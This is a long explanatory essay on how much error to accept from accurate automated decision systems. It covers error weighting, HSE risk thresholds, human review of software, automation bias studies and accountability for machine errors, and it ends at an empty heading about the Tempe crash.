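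The weight given to each kind of error can also change which of two processes is better. Suppose that in 1,000 trials, judges convict 5 innocent people and free 45 guilty ones, so they are 95 percent accurate. A machine convicts 15 innocent people and frees 15 guilty ones, so it is 97 percent accurate. On Blackstone's weighting, the machine does more harm despite being more accurate, because its errors total 15 × 10 + 15 = 165 and the judges' errors total 5 × 10 + 45 = 95.

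*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) disputes this weighting. It traces the principle's rise largely to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and finds that this history gives no compelling reason to keep it. The objection has some merit, since a wrongful fine is far less terrible than a wrongful hanging, and a murderer who goes free may kill again. But this supports setting the weight according to the consequences, and the two kinds of error are very unlikely to be equally bad everywhere. Halvorsen (2004), in *Is it Better that Ten Guilty Persons Go Free*, also treats the maxim as something to interpret rather than as an exact number.

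In medicine, by contrast, missing a disease is often worse than raising a false alarm. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as calling a healthy patient back for a second scan, the clinic should call back anyone whose chance of cancer is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Most of those patients will be healthy, but calling them back will still have been the right decision, provided the second scan is fairly harmless.

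### How safety regulators draw the line

HSE, which has to draw such lines in practice, divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Those in the middle are tolerable if people get something worthwhile in return and the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Those at the bottom are broadly acceptable.

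For risks of death, HSE suggests the following yearly boundaries.

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death to an individual |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable, for workers | above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable, for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable, for both | below about 1 in 1,000,000 |

The limit for the public is ten times as strict as the limit for workers. This fits the idea that people deserve more protection from risks that others impose on them. HSE describes the figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely decide a case, because most industries do much better. Even in construction, the risk in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000.

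If a system with 99.9 percent accuracy made one potentially fatal decision about each member of the public every year, and each error killed, the annual risk of death would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the public limit. HSE did not write these limits for patients, who are already ill and may sensibly accept a dangerous operation. Ordinary driving is close to the public limit. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driving 10,000 miles a year causes about 1.1 deaths annually for every 10,000 drivers, though some of those killed are pedestrians or passengers.

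HSE treats large accidents separately. It proposes that the risk of an accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people is intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It also believes people object more to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each. A regulator who took the same view of software would worry more about a bad update that harmed 50 patients in a day than about 50 unrelated mistakes that each harmed one patient over a year.

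Even when a risk is below the upper limit, British employers must reduce it as far as is *reasonably practicable*. HSE's guidance for its inspectors takes the meaning of this phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The judges held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. Employers must therefore take a precaution even if its burden slightly outweighs its benefit.

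In the hospital example, suppose a check costing £20 per patient would halve the machine's death rate of one in 1,000. For 1,000 patients, the check would cost £20,000 and prevent half a death on average, or £40,000 per death prevented. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million for its own cost-benefit calculations, so under its test the hospital would have to pay for the check, even though the machine's death rate is already a third of the doctors'. If the check cost £5,000 per patient, the figure would be £10 million per death prevented, and the hospital could argue that this was grossly disproportionate. HSE gives no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but it says the disproportion can be larger when the risk is greater.

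A low error rate never justifies the remaining errors by itself, because the duty to take reasonably practicable precautions applies even when the risk is in the broadly acceptable region. HSE will not accept a less safe option just because it is much cheaper, and a company cannot use a lack of money as an excuse.

HSE also has a rule for cases like David's. If a precaution transfers a risk to other people and the hazard is the same, HSE subtracts the new risk from the benefit, as when a fan protects workers by blowing fumes out of a workshop but exposes the neighbours. If the hazard is different, the employer must separately reduce the new risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Whether a machine's errors are the same hazard as a doctor's is debatable. A missed drug interaction seems to be the same hazard whether a doctor or a machine misses it. But a program that mixes up two patients'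 files after a software update seems to create a new hazard, which the hospital would have to deal with even if the program saved lives elsewhere.

The framework is a compromise between the philosophical positions. HSE says its top region rests on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and that comparing costs and benefits predominates below it. This limit is close to what contractualists argue for, and most of the reasoning below it would be familiar to consequentialists. The framework's reasoning already applies to some AI. HSE stated in December 2025 that uses of AI which affect workplace safety need a risk assessment and the same reasonably practicable controls as anything else. It is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, but has said it does not intend to change the principles of the three-region framework.

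### How safe people want machines to be

The public may want a different standard from the regulator's. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 4,566 Americans about this in three studies, and published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

The first study used a nationally representative sample of 1,745 people. Half of them said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, measured as the percentage of accidents it would avoid. The other half answered the same question about a human taxi driver. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. The median respondent estimated that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly required the self-driving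 car to be safer.

People could not rate themselves worse than average on that scale, so the second study asked 896 people where they ranked among American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of them. People were less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human, except at the lowest levels of safety.

In the third study, 1,925 people recruited online answered on the same kind of scale. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 percent. Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves. This lowered their average rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and made them less demanding of human drivers. It had no detectable effect on what they demanded of self-driving cars, so overrating their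 own driving may not be why they set that standard so high.

Acting on these answers could lead to deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands more lives in the United States over 30 years. Part of that gain depends on the assumption that the cars improve faster once many are on the road.

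The survey questions were hypothetical, and presumably few respondents had ever ridden in a driverless car. Shariff and colleagues conducted the third study in May 2018, shortly after an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The question in the second study was also rather confusing, because it described safety as a percentage reduction in risk but asked respondents to answer with a rank. The exact thresholds therefore deserve less trust than the gap between human and machine, which appeared in all three studies.

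### Bias or a defensible standard

Some of the demand is mistaken, because most drivers cannot be in the top quarter. But a careful driver has good reason to want a car that is more than slightly safer than average, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If a sober driver has half the average crash rate, switching to a car that is 10 percent safer than average would raise her rate by 80 percent, even if total deaths fell. Britain's legal standard for self-driving cars avoids part of this problem by using a careful and competent driver as its benchmark.

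Doubt about the evidence is another good reason for a margin. Because it takes billions of miles of driving to measure a death rate precisely, a car that is claimed early on to be 10 percent safer than human drivers could easily be worse. Asking for 50 percent leaves room for error. But such a margin should shrink as the evidence improves. The surveys also asked people to take the level of safety as given. If they did, doubt cannot explain why they wanted more safety from a machine than from a taxi driver.

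That remaining gap is harder to defend, but the duty to do what is reasonably practicable supports a version of it. A carmaker can correct every copy of its software at once, so it is fair to demand more improvement from carmakers than from human drivers. This justifies a duty to keep improving the cars after they are on the road, but not a ban until they are almost perfect, because people the cars would have saved would die in the meantime.

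People also seem to react especially badly when a safety device causes the harm, which psychologists call *betrayal aversion*. Shariff and colleagues describe a study by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. As in David's case, the participants accepted more failures overall to avoid being harmed by the thing meant to protect them. Their choice may be rational. The second vaccine prevents 100 failures for every injury it causes, so refusing it makes sense if an injury is more than 100 times as bad as going unprotected. That could be true of a rare disease that most unprotected people never catch, but not of a disease that would kill half of them.

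A person who refuses a vaccine or a driverless taxi for such reasons mostly bears the consequences herself, and she does not have to justify her choice to anyone with a calculation. A regulator who bans the taxi decides for everyone, including the passengers and pedestrians whom human drivers will kill while the ban lasts, and so should be able to show that the extra safety is worth waiting for.

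## Whether a human check reduces errors

An operator who must take every reasonably practicable precaution will usually think first of having somebody check the machine's decisions. A reviewer can catch errors, but she can also override correct decisions. If the machine is right 99.9 percent of the time, she has 999 chances to override a correct decision for every error she might correct.

### When a reviewer helps

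Suppose the machine's error rate is p, and the reviewer corrects a share d of its wrong decisions and spoils a share f of its right ones. The final error rate is then

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first part is the errors she leaves in place, and the second is the errors she adds. Review reduces errors only if the total is less than p, which is true when

d/f > (1 − p)/p

If a machine is right 90 percent of the time, a human reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one to reduce errors. This threshold rises to 99 times when the machine is right 99 percent of the time, and to 999 times at 99.9 percent.

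A hypothetical pharmacist reviews 100,000 decisions by prescription software that is 99.9 percent reliable. She corrects half of its errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly overrides one in a hundred of its correct decisions (f = 0.01). The software makes 100 errors, and she corrects 50 of them. But she also wrongly overrides 999 of the 99,900 correct decisions, so the total rises from 100 errors to 1,049. The same pharmacist would do much better with less reliable software.

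| Reliability of the software | d/f must exceed | Errors per 100,000 without review | Errors per 100,000 with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 10,000 | 5,900 |
| 99% | 99 | 1,000 | 1,490 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 100 | 1,049 |

Her review starts to do harm once the software is more than about 98 percent reliable, even though she works exactly as before.

This is the problem of rare targets again, with the pharmacist as the detector and the software's errors as the targets. When the software is 99.9 percent reliable, only about 5 percent of her overrides are right. A clinic can test the condition by reviewing each override afterwards and checking whether more overrides corrected an error than created one. It doesn't need to estimate p, d or f.

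A reviewer who approves everything leaves the software's error rate unchanged, while one who always substitutes her own answer makes the pair only as accurate as she would be alone. For the pair to be more accurate than either would be alone, the reviewer has to recognise the cases in which she is more likely than the software to be right.

So far all errors have counted equally. If a spoiled decision is less harmful than the error a correction prevents, the reviewer can spoil more decisions for each error she corrects and still reduce total harm. Suppose the pharmacist's wrong overrides only delay safe tablets by a day, while the software's errors result in people getting dangerous drugs. If a dangerous renewal is 100 times as bad as a delay, the threshold falls from 999 to about 10. Her d/f is 50, well above that. She prevents 50 dangerous renewals and causes 999 delays, which together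 are about as bad as ten dangerous renewals.

The weights can also make the test stricter. If a police officer reviews software that clears suspects, and his wrong overrides jail innocent people, Blackstone's ratio would raise the threshold from 999 to 9,990. A reviewer's powers therefore matter a great deal. A pharmacist who can hold a renewal but cannot issue one the software refused can do only limited damage.

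The test is also easier to pass for a reviewer who sees only doubtful cases. Suppose the software flags 1,000 of the 100,000 renewals, and these contain 80 of its 100 errors. It is wrong in 8 percent of the flagged cases, so d/f needs to exceed only 11.5. With the same d and f as before, the pharmacist corrects 40 errors and spoils about 9 correct decisions, so the total number of errors falls from 100 to about 69. In practice the gain might be smaller, because cases that are hard for the software may be hard for her too. If the software flagged cases at random, the 1,000 would contain about one error, and she would introduce more errors than she corrected.

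### What the experiments found

Few studies report d and f, but many have compared people alone, machines alone and the two together on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the human-machine systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's output.

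The results are expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a lead of 5 points. Using g makes it possible to combine experiments that measured performance in different ways.

On average, people working with a machine did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or machine, working alone (g = −0.23). When the task was to choose between fixed options, such as a diagnosis from a list, the shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or picture, the pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone, although that gain could have been due to chance.

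The result depended heavily on whether people or the machine did better alone. When people did better, the pairs beat both (g = 0.46), and when the machine did better, the pairs fell well short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

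At 73 percent reliability, the override condition requires a d/f of only 2.7. With the birds, people cut the error rate from 27 to 10 percent, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes. With the hotel reviews, their d/f was below 2.7. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They did not test this directly, but if it is true, human review is most effective on tasks where the AI is least reliable.

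The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an October 2026 update by the same authors, covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will do so again as new studies appear. The October run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. It found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

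The second figure is less certain than the first, because only 171 results, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the results vary widely between experiments and mix gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work in English. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers.

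Another reason to treat the shortfall with some caution is that "the better of the two" is chosen after the scores are in, so the winner's score probably includes some luck. A hospital has to choose beforehand, when it may not know whether its doctors or its software are better. On the other hand, an experiment can only measure corrections if the machine errs fairly often, as it did in the bird and hotel review experiments. The averages may therefore make human review look more useful than it would be with a machine that is right 99.9 percent of the time, where the override condition is much stricter.

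If a hospital must keep its doctors in charge for legal or ethical reasons, the relevant comparison is between doctors with and without software, and on average the software makes them better. If the hospital could let the software work alone, the relevant comparison is between the software with and without doctors, and doctors have a poor record of improving its results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked on written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Some individual results are better than the averages suggest. In the large Swedish trial of breast screening, for example, radiologists with AI support found more cancers.

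### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can be very strong, even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with a supposed AI system suggesting a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

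| Experience of radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the wrongly labelled images. These percentages do not measure how well the same radiologists would have rated those 12 images unaided, so some of the gap could be because those images were harder to rate.

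A pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026, made that comparison with a commercial system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. In terms of the override condition, d fell by almost half because the readers could see the AI's answer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently when they had AI. The study was small, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening.

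Some experts resist false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* tested nine readers on scans of blood vessels in the brain. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called normal fell from 63 to 23 percent. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 percent. However, each figure comes from only 30 readings.

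Rare errors make a reviewer's job harder in another way. A doctor who checks 50 decisions a day by a machine that is right 99.9 percent of the time will meet an error about once every 20 working days. If she catches half of them, she will make about one useful correction every two months. The rest of the time, checking carefully takes longer than clicking "approve" and has the same visible result, so her attention is very likely to drift.

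People in industry worried about this long before AI. Gaube and colleagues point to decades of research on automation in aviation and nuclear power, including *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever could not be automated. That usually includes watching for failures, which people do badly when almost nothing happens, and taking over when the machine cannot handle a situation. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but operators who rarely do the work by hand get little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom require intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Drivers who supervise a car's automation face the same difficulty, with only seconds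 to react.

It is more doubtful whether using AI makes doctors less skilled. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before it was introduced to 22.4 percent in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

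In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) cautions that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. A change in habits could also explain the result. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when detection software was on, and doctors might keep such a habit when it is off.

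A larger study from Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
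|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. They could have missed a modest loss or gain, especially because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

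The evidence for skill loss in medicine is much weaker than the evidence for automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats aviation as the best-established example of skill loss. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at following the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, which are the skills an overseer needs. As a counterexample, the paper cites reviews of classroom studies which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

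### What a person can add

The best reason to keep human review is that people often have information the machine lacks. A patient may mention at the pharmacy counter that her tablets make her faint, or the pharmacist may remember that she collected a new medicine last week. Researchers who study prediction use the term "broken-leg problem" for cases where a formula omits a decisive fact.

A reviewer with such knowledge can meet even the strict condition for a machine that is right 99.9 percent of the time, because overrides based on it are seldom wrong. Suppose the pharmacist may override the software only when she can name a relevant fact that it did not have. She might correct only 20 of its 100 errors, but if she changes only 5 correct decisions to wrong ones, the total falls to 85 errors. A reviewer who intervenes rarely and for good reason can therefore do more good than one who catches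 half of all errors. The rule would probably also make her overrides easier to audit.

People and machines also tend to fail differently. Sánchez contrasts doctors, who may settle on a diagnosis too early, with software that has learned a misleading pattern from its training data. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes the hope that doctors and AI will catch each other's errors, but says recent studies cast doubt on this. In the Nottingham experiment, readers working alone found 71 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed, so their errors clearly differed from the machine's. But they lost much of that advantage when they saw the AI's output first.

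A third argument is that a human check helps more in unfamiliar conditions. If a new scanner or a bad update raises the machine's error rate from 0.1 to 30 percent, the required d/f falls from 999 to about 2.3. With 1,000 renewals a day, the pharmacist would prevent about 143 errors on such a day. But she adds between nine and ten on each normal day, so she would reduce errors overall only if more than about one day in 16 were bad. This assumes that she goes on reviewing in the same way, whereas a sensible pharmacist who noticed so many errors would stop the software and ring the supplier.

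A person over the loop who watches the daily totals can notice that refusals have doubled and stop the software, without reviewing every renewal or touching correct decisions on normal days. The totals can also show problems that individual reviewers overlook. Sánchez describes a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. Doctors can recognise an obvious contradiction at the bedside, but routine use had not revealed the program's poor performance across patients as a whole.

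It is uncertain how long people will keep an advantage in unfamiliar conditions. Margondai and colleagues list new kinds of problem among the areas where humans still do better than AI, but say the human advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. A shrinking advantage is a poor basis for a permanent rule. Missing information is likely to last longer as a reason for review, at least while patients tell pharmacists things they don't tell the software.

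### Designing a useful check

A common remedy for automation bias is to tell reviewers more about the machine. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for this is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI.

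Dividing the work looks more promising. The person does the parts that people do better, instead of deciding the whole case after the machine has already done so. For example, the software might compare the patient's drugs with a database of interactions while the pharmacist asks about side effects and whether the patient actually takes the tablets. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate tasks in advance, and their results were encouraging but inconclusive. By 2026, some division of labour was associated with better results, including when compared with whichever of the person or machine did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

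Sending only uncertain cases to a person leaves fewer cases to check, and reviewers may also prefer working this way. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about strategies such as concentrating on borderline cases or looking for the AI's weaknesses. Faas and colleagues were studying how people experienced the work, so these preferences do not show which approach catches more errors.

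Referral still depends on software that can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, but Margondai and colleagues report that language models tend to state a confidence of 80 to 100 percent whether or not their answers are right. A clinic should therefore have somebody check a random sample of unflagged cases before relying on the flags. If the sample contains many errors, the software is failing to flag cases that need review.

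In another design, the person judges first and then sees the machine's answer. This should preserve the independent judgement that the Nottingham readers lost. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, which is how a second opinion should work. About as many changed it because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. It therefore makes sense to record the first judgement, so that an auditor can see what the machine changed.

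When the doctor judges first, someone must also settle her disagreements with the machine. Suppose the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, the doctor errs once in 100, and their errors are independent. In 100,000 cases they will disagree about 1,098 times, and the machine will be right in 999 of these. A third person who settles the disagreements must be right more than 91 percent of the time to improve on the machine alone, and may well side with the doctor too often if he doesn't know how often the machine is right. The doctor must also do all the work she would have done without the machine, so this design is easiest to justify where a mistake would be very serious.

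Operators can also adjust the machine to make the kind of error that people catch more easily. Chen's team recommends that suppliers concentrate on reducing misses, because readers may dismiss a false alarm but are less likely to look for a cancer that the AI has not marked. Their evidence that readers dismiss false alarms is modest. With AI, readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy cases that it had marked as suspicious, up from 21 percent without it, so they still recalled most of these women. Readers also took longer when the AI made more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for an image with none and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

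Finally, an operator can plant errors. Airport security software, for example, adds pictures of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real luggage. For prescriptions, the system would now and then show the pharmacist a wrong recommendation and cancel it if she approved it. This would give her a reason to stay alert and the clinic a way to measure d. If she made 50 decisions a day and the system were 99.9 percent reliable, she would take about nine years to encounter 100 real errors. With two planted errors a week, she would encounter 100 in about a year. A sample of that size is enough to estimate her correction rate to within about 10 percentage points.

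Planted errors could also make the pharmacist so suspicious that she overrides more correct decisions. With software this reliable, a small increase in f would outweigh a large increase in d. Even a pharmacist who catches half of the software's errors reduces the total only if she wrongly overrides fewer than one in 2,000 of its correct decisions. By the rule of three, the clinic would need to see its pharmacist review about 6,000 correct decisions without a wrong override before it could be confident that she meets that standard.

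## Who answers for a wrong decision

A human check that fails to reduce errors may still seem worth having because it provides someone to hold accountable when a decision goes wrong. Whether that is a good reason to have the check depends on what accountability involves and whether the accountable person must be the one who made the decision.

### The parts of accountability

Suppose prescription software renews a woman's blood pressure tablets even though they interact badly with a new medicine she is taking, and she faints and breaks her hip. She may want an explanation, somebody to blame, money for her lost wages, and a change that protects other patients. She could easily get some of these without the others, for example if a hospital paid her promptly but never told her what happened.

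Whoever explains the decision must be able to find out why the software renewed the prescription. If a doctor approved the renewal, she can give her reasons, although people do not always remember them accurately. If the software acted alone, the clinic has to work out which records the software read and which it lacked. The clinic can do this even though no person made the decision, provided it kept the data and employs someone who understands the data and can answer the patient's questions.

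Compensation doesn't need a human decision-maker either, since a doctor's employer or insurer usually pays for her mistakes. Changing the process is also mostly a job for institutions, because a doctor can be more careful but can't rewrite software that 500 hospitals use.

Blame is harder to assign to an institution. People resent companies, and courts can fine them, but shareholders who had nothing to do with the decision bear most of the cost of a fine. Many victims would feel that something was missing if no person was at fault. But that person could be someone who didn't decide the victim's case, such as a manager who bought the software knowing that it couldn't read another hospital's records.

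### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers claim that when a machine causes harm, it can be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Such a harm is called a *responsibility gap*, a term that comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the usual division of responsibility between a product's user and its manufacturer. If somebody burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this division fails for machines that learn.

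1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee what a machine that learned its behaviour will do in a particular case.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm it does in that case.

People ordinarily hold someone responsible only for what that person can control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody would blame the technician.

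Matthias argues that learning machines are similar because programmers have gradually given up control. In a conventional program, somebody wrote every line and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights, so engineers can discover it only by testing how the network behaves. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while people use them, so their makers have to permit errors. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

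Matthias argues that a high success rate doesn't rule out errors or settle who is responsible for them, even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance. Presumably he would say the same of software that is right 99.9 percent of the time. He also rejects the suggestion that an expert should check every output and take responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and he points out that nobody would need it if an expert were available. This objection is weaker where hospitals use software alongside their doctors, but those doctors may not be able to check the output properly.

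In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He thought that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for something they could neither predict nor control, and meaningless to punish a machine that cannot suffer. Because he also held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. Matthias instead thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its moral practices and laws to them.

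### Replies to the argument

The argument's main weakness is that it requires people to foresee the particular harm. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, if anyone, but we still blame him for killing a pedestrian because he knew what kind of harm he was risking. A clinic whose software makes one error in a thousand decisions can likewise foresee that some patients will get the wrong drug. It also controls whether to use the software, for which patients, and when to stop. Matthias partly accepts this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

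But being responsible for deploying a machine does not always mean deserving blame. The drunk driver deserves blame because he took an unreasonable risk. If the clinic tested its software thoroughly and took every reasonably practicable precaution, it may have done nothing wrong, even though the woman broke her hip. Her injury would then be part of the residual error, and it seems nobody would deserve blame for it, just as nobody deserves blame when a careful surgeon loses a patient. Matthias himself says that when an accident is nobody's fault, as on Mars, society bears the cost. The woman would have a much stronger complaint if she also got no explanation and no money.

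The law can separate compensation from blame. In a *negligence* claim, the victim has to show that somebody took too little care. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, explains the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to decide this. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose wrong renewals injure one patient in 100,000, at a cost of $1 million each. The expected loss is $10 per renewal. If a $5 check would have prevented these injuries, a clinic that left it out was negligent and has to pay. If the check would have cost $15, the clinic was not negligent, and an injured patient gets nothing.

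Under *strict liability*, the company pays whether or not it was careless. This makes a large difference to victims of residual error, since many could not show that anybody was careless.

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work, which is why many hospitals pay for their staff's mistakes. But the rule normally requires an employee who did something wrong. If software decides alone, there may be no such employee, and a victim could lose a route to compensation that she would have had if a doctor had made the decision. Strict liability would restore that route, as would a law that treated the software's mistakes as the company's own.

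Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, prefers negligence. He argues that strict liability would act as a tax on innovation and that it suits products that stay the same, not software that changes after release. To make negligence easier to prove, he would presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. But a developer could follow such a standard and still injure somebody. It seems fairer for a company that profits from thousands of correct decisions to pay for the occasional wrong one than for the injured patient to do so, and the company can spread the cost across all its customers.

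Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our ways of holding people responsible are varied and flexible enough to deal with harm from new technology. This seems correct for explanation, compensation and change, provided the law gives somebody those duties. The disagreement about blame is partly about words. If everyone acted reasonably and a patient died anyway, philosophers can still disagree about whether to call the lack of a culprit a gap.

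### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is blaming someone who doesn't deserve it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where people misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over the machine. A car's crumple zone takes the damage to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in business, the nearest human operator takes the damage in a moral crumple zone, protecting the technology's reputation.

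Htin gives the example of social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk. If they override it and a child dies, people blame them for ignoring the data. If they follow it and it turns out to be biased, people blame them for that too.

Besides being unfair to the operator, this kind of blame can prevent improvements. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that blaming the person who made the final decision may not lead to the right structural remedies. A hospital that sacks a pharmacist for missing an error may think it has fixed the problem, even though her replacement gets the same software and the same ten seconds per case.

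### The fatal crash in Tempe

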